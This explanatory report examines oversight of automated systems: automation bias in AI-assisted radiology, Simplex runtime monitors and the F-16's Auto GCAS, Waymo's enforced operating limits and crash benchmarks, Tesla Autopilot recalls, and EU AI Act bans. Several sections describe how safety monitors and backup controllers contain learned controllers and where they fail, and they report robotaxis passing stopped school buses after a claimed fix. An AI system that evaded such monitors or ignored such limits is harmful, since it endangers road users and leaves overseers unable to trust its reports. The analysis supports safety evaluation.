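A second reply is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested making participants wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants liked them less, which could lead employers to abandon them.

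Early judgments can also make people too resistant to good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Requiring a provisional answer therefore lowers *w* but may raise *r*, so by the formula above it is worth doing only when the AI errs often enough.

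Screening programmes can avoid the dilemma by keeping the judgments separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither had flagged it. The AI could not influence the first two readings, but unlike MASAI, this arrangement does not reduce radiologists' work.

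The third reply is to give people more time to decide, and the forced wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. But a common reason for buying an AI system is to handle more cases with the same staff, and a hospital or benefits office that buys one for this reason has an incentive to shorten each check.

Overseers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening among the tasks with the strongest randomised evidence that AI helps. Yet in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that experienced doctors in Poland did worse without AI after their clinics introduced it. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from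 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to give evidence that its form of oversight works, without proposing to remove people from decisions. The public could review that case before the system came into use. MASAI provides such evidence for breast screening, because it counted the cancers that the radiologists and the AI missed together. Few uses in Annex III of the AI Act would be as easy to test, since a wrongly refused benefit does not come to light within two years the way a tumour often does.

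The company can also take back liability. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by employees of IDx-DR's maker, states that the product "assumes liability arising from system failure or misdiagnosis". That answers Green's concern about blame for errors by the test itself, but the clinic must still make sure patients without a result see an eye doctor.

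## Flight records: backup controllers that take over

A human check fails when the person is distracted or unconscious, and in a fighter aircraft that can be fatal within seconds. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used an automatic check on the pilot in many of its F-16s, a simple controller that takes over when a crash is imminent. Engineers would like to use the same design to contain learned controllers.

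### How the Simplex architecture works

The design is the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system's safety while it runs. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four main parts:

- The main controller does the ordinary work. It can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it.
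- The backup controller carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop or pulling up. In the traditional design it is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- The monitor predicts whether the vehicle is about to break a written safety condition.
- The switch passes on the main controller's commands until the monitor predicts a violation, and then passes on the backup's.

The monitor must hand over control before a violation occurs, while the backup can still recover. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time. At each step, the monitor calculates where the main controller's next command would lead, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the manoeuvre would succeed, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

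The backup always takes over in time, because the check at the previous step confirmed that it could recover from the present state. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the main controller does. Engineers can retrain or replace the main controller without repeating the proof. But as with a shield, the guarantee depends on correct sensors and an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

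### Switching too early or too late

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at *v* = 100 metres per second, and the backup's pull-up reduces that speed by *a* = 40 metres per second every second. Before it levels off, the aircraft loses

*v*²/(2*a*) = 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 metres

The monitor must hand over control by that height. If it did so a tenth of a second later, at 115 metres, the aircraft would hit the ground during the pull-up, still sinking at 28 metres per second. If the aircraft had to roll upright first, it might need another second and another 100 metres.

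A monitor that handed over at 1,000 metres would leave a wide margin, but it would also interrupt dives that the pilot was about to end. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that a takeover was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, which in the example means below 275 metres. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16's system acts with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds to spare, which here would be between 150 and 205 metres. The computer could still recover the aircraft at that height, but a pilot would have too little time to do so unaided.

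### Smooth filters and unverified backups

Switching can be abrupt, which wears out machinery and alarms passengers. A smooth filter instead changes the main controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. If *u*₀ is the command the main controller wants, the filter finds the command *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*₀‖²

among all commands that keep the vehicle in a recoverable state. Chow and colleagues' office robot used a similar correction for each step. Hobbs and colleagues note that such filters intervene more gently but generally need more computing power.

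Another variant removes the need to verify the backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), an unverified backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's command. A checker simulates the sequence and stores it only if the vehicle would stay safe indefinitely, for example by ending in a permanent holding circle. If the next sequence is unsafe or arrives late, the vehicle follows the stored one.

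Mehmood and colleagues proved that this is safe if the checker is correct, its model is accurate and the vehicle starts with a safe sequence. They then simulated neural networks flying 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the checker, but with it all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a backup to the pilot, who is the main controller. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, and repeatedly calculates the path a recovery would follow. When that path is about to touch the terrain, plus a safety margin, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). It returns control once the aircraft is clear. Unlike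 ACAS Xu, which advises on avoiding other aircraft, Auto GCAS acts without the pilot and only prevents collisions with the ground.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The software does not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed.

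Earlier safeguards on the F-16 could only warn the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six different warning systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to a warning, and others learned to ignore warnings that came too early. This comparison over time has no control group, but it suggests that being able to take control of the aircraft matters more than adding another alarm.

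Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the laboratory's tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate below about 0.2% per pull-up, but only in situations like those the test pilots staged.

### How officials count saves

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, could not tell at first whether the system or the student had recovered it, but the cockpit display recording showed that it was the system. Calling a recovery a save also requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. That judgment is more reliable for Auto GCAS than for an early warning because Auto GCAS takes over late.

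That was the fourth save. The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Two undated pages give higher totals. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Most likely, the manufacturer updated its count after one more save. Parts of Lockheed Martin's page date from about 2019, but the total of 12 was probably added after July 2020.

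The figure for lives saved may be too high. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* records 34 ground collisions and 24 deaths in Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004. At that ratio, preventing 12 collisions would have saved eight or nine lives.

The same figures make the number of aircraft saved believable. The first ten saves averaged about 1.7 a year, when only part of the fleet had the system, compared with about 2.6 collisions a year earlier.

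### The 98% estimate

The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but does not explain how it reached this figure. Before the system entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials hoped to cut the risk by 98%, so the estimate predates the field record.

There are too few saves to confirm a low failure rate. Even if the system had stopped 12 collisions out of 12, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same calculation used for any test record with no failures. Showing a failure rate of 2% or less would take about 150 saves in a row.

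A count of saves also lacks a denominator. Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot who reviewed the programme in 2003, found the same fault in the study that had helped to halt the programme in the 1990s. "The study I received did not have denominators," Mapes told Shapiro, and adding flying hours showed how many deaths the system could address. To measure the relative reduction in ground collisions now, an analyst would need the flying hours of the equipped aircraft and the number that still hit the ground. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the laboratory, considers ground collisions "essentially solved" on the F-16 models that received the system first, which suggests a large reduction but does not give its size.

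### Crashes it did not prevent

Two F-16 pilots died in ground or sea collisions in late 2014, when installation of the system had just begun. One became disoriented during an approach to land. The system does not activate during landing, so it might not have saved that pilot even if the aircraft had carried it.

Lost navigation data is another gap, because Auto GCAS cannot work without the aircraft's position. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a fatal night flight in December 2020 on which satellite navigation degraded soon after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that another F-16 crashed in December 2023 after its main and backup navigation systems failed, though the pilot ejected safely. Neither crash is a known failure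 of Auto GCAS.

It also cannot help with most other causes of a crash. An F-16 crashed in California in late 2025 after its engine lost thrust (Stassis, 2026, *'Misaligned' fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash*). Collisions between aircraft cause about a quarter of F-16 losses. The laboratory successfully tested a combined system for both kinds of collision in 2017, but could not put it into service because it lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

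### The risk ratio

A count of saves leaves out any crash that the safeguard itself causes. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a contractor report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), include those crashes by using a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (collisions outside the system's scope + collisions it fails to stop + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system

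Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, ten still happen during landing, three happen despite a pull-up, and the system causes two by reacting to a hill that is not there. The risk ratio is 15/100, or 0.15, a relative reduction of 85%. A list of saves would show 87 successes and omit the two crashes the system caused. A ratio above 1 would mean the system caused more collisions than it prevented.

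LeClair and colleagues want to bring Auto GCAS to small private aircraft, and propose that it should create a danger of collision no more than once in 100,000 flight hours en route and once in 10,000 near airports. US general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2019, so the en-route limit alone would allow about as many dangerous activations as there are now fatal accidents. That limit is acceptable only if pilots nearly always disconnect the system in time, which LeClair and colleagues consider likely in clear daylight but harder in cloud.

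Their own test covered 53 flights and 61 hours. The system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the test exposed critical software faults. Showing through flights that the system meets the en-route limit would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous activation, so they recommend large numbers of randomised simulations. Backups on small aircraft are also weaker, because the autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. The backup would normally have to take over earlier, which would annoy pilots more often. Early flight data suggest that a choice of several escape paths can partly make up for this.

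### Emergency Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over when the pilot cannot fly. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* reports that more than 2,000 aircraft have it. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding to prompts. It then chooses an airport using weather reports and stored terrain data, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

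The FAA first certified it in 2020, and it was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system engaged automatically. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They let the system finish the flight because of cloud, mountains and ice, and it landed the plane near Denver.

The landing showed that the whole sequence can work outside a test, and AIN writes that the technology "proved itself" that day. But one success on its own rules out only failure rates above 95%, and two conscious pilots were on board for this one.

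### Evidence for learned controllers

Auto GCAS compares a fixed manoeuvre with a stored map, and Autoland follows programmed procedures, so neither system learned its safety function from data. Their records therefore support the architecture but provide no evidence on whether learned control is safe.

The architecture should in principle work just as well around a neural network, because its guarantee does not depend on the main controller. But the F-16 is an easy case for the monitor because the ground does not move, engineers have mapped it, and pulling up nearly always helps. A car's monitor would have to detect pedestrians, probably with another learned network. Zheng and colleagues, who propose a Simplex layer around systems that use large AI models, warn that sensor noise and distribution shift can corrupt the scene description these safeguards rely on.

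A learned controller might also need rescuing far more often than a trained pilot. If a backup fails once in 1,000 takeovers, the F-16's rate of 1.7 saves a year would mean one crash about every 600 years. If a learned controller needed rescuing once an hour, the same backup would allow a crash every 1,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat runtime assurance as supplementing confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

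Tests on real machines have not yet established how well the combination works. Chow and colleagues did not report any office trips without the safety filter for comparison. In February 2026, the American aerospace engineers' society relayed a report (AIAA, 2026) that Air Force test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile. The report is evidence that the AI can work in flight, but it does not mention a backup taking over.

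Flight tests have also shown that a sophisticated main controller can fail. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the April 2026 crash of a prototype combat drone to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. The article does not describe the autopilot as learned. A separate backup could have helped only if the drone was still recoverable after the fault and the fault had not affected the sensors and controls the backup needed.

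## Road records: operating limits that are enforced or only advised

Learned control has a long field record on roads, which it still lacks in aircraft. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Tesla has put Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, in more than two million US cars. Waymo's software enforces the limits on where its cars drive, while Autopilot has left much of that decision to the driver.

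### How a car keeps to its operating domain

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed an automated driving system to handle. For a robotaxi, it might be the surface streets of one city, by day and night, in any weather short of flooding.

A map is the simplest way to enforce the domain. Engineers mark the roads the car may use and the route planner uses only those, so a passenger cannot book a trip outside the area. Before a trip, the software can also check that the weather is within the domain's limits and that the sensors are clean and working. If a check fails, the car does not set off. It repeats the checks on the way, and if conditions move outside the domain, it makes a safe stop by pulling over or, if it can't, slowing to a halt in its lane. The safe stop is a backup manoeuvre like the F-16's automatic pull-up,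 but less dependable, because a stationary car on a fast road is itself a hazard.

A car needs only its position to obey a map limit, but a limit on fog or flooding works only if someone, or the car itself, notices the conditions. Waymo had trouble with this second kind of limit twice in 2026. A recall letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While its engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had the changes by 20 April.

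Then the cars began driving into closed construction zones on freeways. After more than a dozen incidents, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars and paused its freeway service, according to Miller (2026) in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. In late November, Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the problem was still unsolved and the cars were staying off freeways. In both cases the software had handled a hazard badly, and Waymo used limits to keep the cars away from it. The freeway limit makes trips slower for passengers.

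### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. The figures run to the end of June 2026 and count every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
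| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. The published reduction implies that Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 58. A count that small could easily change by chance, and its 95% confidence interval extends to almost nine. Nine crashes would still be about 85% below the benchmark. The difference between three crashes and the benchmark's 58 amounts to one serious crash avoided for every five million miles.

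The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 predicted, and in seven that involved pedestrians, against 93. A robotaxi has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind, and rear-end collisions were only 48% below the prediction, at 88 against 169. They make up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths, because it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference.

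### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and then make three choices that affect the result.

Crashes per mile understate a human driver's chance of being in a crash, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. This is the right comparison because when a Waymo car collides with an ordinary car, the company's count includes only its own car and its own miles.

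A fair benchmark also depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a city has a quiet half with one crash per million miles and a busy half with five, and residents do 80% of their driving in the quiet half. The city's average is 1.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the busy half, their benchmark should be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5, or 3.8. Waymo reweights its benchmark this way. The adjustment can raise the benchmark considerably, so it needs to be accurate. San Francisco has by far the highest benchmark for serious crashes, at 0.39 per million miles compared with 0.10 in Phoenix, and accounts for more than half of the 58 predicted. But if the San Francisco figure were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would drop only from 95% to 93%.

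The last choice corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Because Waymo has to report every injury crash, Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" to include these unreported crashes. Without the correction, the reduction in that row would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows are not corrected, which probably makes the human record look slightly better than it is.

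### Who checks the figures

Waymo's employees chose the method and did the calculations, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Several things limit how far that interest could distort it. The crash counts come from reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues also published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in a 2025 study that broke down the comparison by crash type for the first 56.7 million driverless miles. The peer review covered the method and those miles, which are about a fifth of the present total, but not later updates to the figures.

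Insurance claims provide another check. The insurer Swiss Re led a study of 3.8 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no claims for bodily injury. A second study covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers. It also found 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so the difference is not just due to older cars with worse brakes. The check is only partly independent, because three of the first study's six authors also wrote papers with Kusano on Waymo's crash benchmarks.

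Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change safety on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but a city deciding whether to replace professional taxi drivers would want the stricter comparison. Even if those drivers had serious crashes at half the average driver's rate, Waymo's rate would be about 90% lower than theirs.

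The effect of missing police reports is harder to assess. Waymo classes a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. With three confirmed cases, one missing case would raise the rate by a third, and it would take about nine to bring the reduction below 80%.

### What the comparison cannot say about limits

The comparison measures the combined effect of the sensors, the driving software, the remote staff who advise the cars in unclear situations, and the operating limits, so it does not show how much each contributes. The benchmark also excludes much of any safety benefit from the limits. Staying off freeways and out of snow changes a car's risk, but Waymo compares its cars with people driving on the same kinds of street in cities where snow is rare. The result therefore measures how well the cars drive inside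 their domain and does not estimate how many crashes they would have had outside it.

The operating limits may still affect the comparison. The benchmark does not account for time of day or rain. If Waymo keeps its cars off the road in the worst storms while people continue driving, part of the 95% comes from avoiding those storms.

Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment appears to have fallen as its service grew, which suggests that narrow limits are not the main reason for the low rates. Waymo earlier reported 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The current totals imply a rate of about 0.23 for the 200 million miles since then. If easy conditions explained the record, expanding the service should have raised the rate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the mix of cities changed and the way crashes were counted may have changed too.

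The headline figures leave out incidents like those on the freeways. They compare crashes on surface streets only, so they would exclude a crash in a freeway work zone, and a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash on any road.

### Autopilot and the attentive driver

Engineers class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Drivers largely decided where and how to use it. The limit on its use was only advisory away from highways and in environments it was not designed for, and NHTSA objected that people could switch it on there.

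NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out what the regulator found when it examined 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious system. Most of the others fell into three groups:

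- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had probably switched off the steering by turning the wheel, perhaps without noticing, while the cruise control kept going.

The investigators then asked whether an attentive driver could have prevented the frontal crashes. In 109 cases, they could measure how long the hazard had been visible before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these cases, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 155 metres in five seconds. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight cases. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where the investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact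 or not at all.

One of the fatal crashes happened in July 2023 near Warrenton, Virginia, on a rural highway with cross traffic. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. A map-based limit restricting Autopilot to roads without cross traffic would have prevented its use there, although the driver might still have crashed without Autopilot.

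The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so the car's check was not measuring attention. NHTSA also found that Tesla, unlike its competitors, combined weak checks on the driver with a system that could be used almost anywhere. When a driver corrected the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. Rival systems paused and then resumed, which encourages drivers to stay involved in driving. The Tesla system's name also invites the automation bias that radiologists showed.

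None of this gives a failure rate. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and mostly when an airbag or similar device has fired. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported US crashes. The 956 cases are therefore an incomplete count with no reliable mileage to divide it by, the same problem that Mapes found in the early study of F-16 crashes. They show how people failed while using Autopilot, but not whether people crashed more often with it than without it.

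### The 2023 recall

Tesla has long maintained that Autopilot is not self-driving and requires a fully attentive driver, as The Washington Times (2024) reports. On that view, a crash with ten seconds' warning is the driver's failure. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla agreed to a voluntary recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", but conceded that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. Deciding who is to blame matters in court but makes little difference to how well an advisory limit protects people.

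The remedy was a software update for 2,031,220 cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

1. Drivers could choose a setting in which overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably.
2. Away from highways, the car demanded more attention as it approached traffic lights and stop signs.
3. It watched the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
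4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
5. On two models, the warnings became larger and moved up the screen.

The suspension is the only enforced limit, and it applies only after the driver has been inattentive. Tesla could have used the car's position to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but it kept the feature available there and asked the driver to be more careful.

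NHTSA opened a query into the remedy on 25 April 2024, four months after the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, spread over the same three groups as before, none with a reported injury. NHTSA's engineers tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered and could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The first part of the remedy was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the third part after releasing it.

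These are good reasons for doubt, but the 20 crashes do not establish that the remedy failed. An update that prevented most crashes would still leave some in a fleet of two million cars. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles were driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the update, which would make it possible to calculate crash rates. NHTSA does not appear to have published an answer or closed the query.

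Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the update by January 2026. Few safety measures achieve such coverage, which makes it more frustrating that nobody outside the company can tell how many crashes the update prevented.

### A visibility check that warned too late

FSD, which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), automatically checks one of the conditions it depends on, clear camera visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and has since relied on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind. The company therefore added software that detects poor visibility and warns the driver to take over.

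In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD software to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's replies, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

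Both parts of the safeguard failed together because the same poor camera image kept the system from detecting the car in front and from recognising that its view was impaired. A separate sensor, such as radar, would be less likely to fail at the same time as the cameras, though it would introduce errors of its own.

Tesla began work on an improved version of the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Even if it had prevented all three, six would still have happened. NHTSA suspects that there were more than nine, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made it hard to identify every crash with FSD engaged. It is also examining six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

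A better detector would still only warn the driver. To enforce the limit, the car would have to slow down and stop, or block FSD from starting, and both would require it to detect the fog.

### The school bus fix

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's software included this rule, along with a feature that moved the car along if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while children might be crossing.

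Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. By then the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passings and was not convinced that the problem was solved. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve it.

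The district instead asked for a use limit that would keep robotaxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo would comply. Waymo declined and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

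More incidents followed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, is examining two from January 2026 and lists the school district and Waymo as parties to the case. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the fix, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the violations it had identified came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

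Most violations came after the update, but that period was also much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, and about fifty between then and the query. Even if the update had cut weekly violations by 80%, the later period could still contain slightly more than half of them. If the violations really stopped in March, however, the later ones all occurred within about four months of the update. In that case, the update can have cut weekly violations by no more than about half at first, and something later must have caused the rest of the drop. NHTSA has not released the count needed to determine how much the update reduced violations.

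Austin's proposal would not have depended on any of this, because a car parked at 7.30 in the morning cannot pass a school bus, however badly its software predicts what the bus will do. Some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who by Waymo's figures have about 0.17 serious crashes per million miles in Austin, where the company has recorded none. Over a few hours a day in one city, that would mean few extra crashes, and a temporary limit would have allowed time to find out whether the fix worked. A permanent limit would be harder to justify, since human drivers pass school buses illegally too.

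### Why the two fleets cannot be compared

Waymo's three serious crashes and Autopilot's 14 deaths are not comparable enough to credit the difference to enforcement. Waymo's figure is a rate, with every injury crash counted and every mile known. The Autopilot figure comes from crashes that investigators selected, and the miles driven are not known. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets in a few cities, while Tesla's customers drive anywhere in the country, often at highway speed, where a crash is more likely to kill.

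A human is supposed to catch Autopilot's errors, so its record reflects both the human's driving and the software's. Waymo's cars also have more sensors, and Waymo owns its fleet, so it can take every car off the road or redraw every map within days. Any of these differences could matter more than whether the limit is enforced.

### What a test of the limit would need

To measure the effect of a limit, researchers would need to compare the same cars running the same software with and without it. Tesla is well placed to run such a test because it can update cars remotely. It could use map data to block Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, starting with a random half of the fleet and adding the rest a few months later. Because every car would eventually get the limit, this would be easier to defend than withholding it from some cars permanently.

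The researchers would have to count all crashes on the affected roads, including those with Autopilot off, because drivers who lose Autopilot still make the trip. The limit helps only if they crash less often without it. A count of Autopilot crashes alone would fall sharply even if total crashes did not. A robotaxi study would likewise have to include the human-driven trips that passengers take when the robotaxi's operating limits rule out the journey.

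The number of miles needed depends on which crashes researchers count. If a limit halved injury crashes from 1.34 to 0.67 per million miles, they would need roughly 50 crashes in one group and 25 in the other to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 37 million miles in each group. If it halved serious-injury crashes from 0.02 per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.01, they would need about 2.5 billion miles in each group, nine times what Waymo has driven. All of those miles have to be in the conditions that the limit excludes, such as heavy rain or roads with cross traffic, because elsewhere both groups would drive under the same rules.

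## Compliance records: bans, licences and restricted access

Waymo can keep its cars off freeways by changing a map. Most limits on how people use AI instead rest on a law, a contract or a decision about who gets access. They work only if someone can notice a breach and has the power to stop it. Records of fines, approvals and closed accounts show what the enforcers did, but seldom whether fewer people came to harm.

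### Practices the EU bans

The EU AI Act bans some uses outright, however accurate the system is. The European Commission lists nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
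- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, which covers "nudification" apps, takes effect in December 2026. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to search for an abducted child if a court or independent authority approves.

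National regulators can order a system off the market and fine a large company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches can be harder to find than to punish. A nudification app has to advertise, so a regulator can find it by searching an app store. But an employer can run emotion recognition on recorded staff calls without anyone outside the firm knowing, and a regulator would probably learn of it only through a complaint.

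The number of fines depends partly on which breaches are easy to find. To tell whether the February 2025 ban on analysing employees' emotions reduced the practice, an analyst would need to know how many employers did it before the ban and how many do it now. The ban may also have persuaded companies not to build emotion-analysis products for workplaces, which would leave no enforcement record.

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

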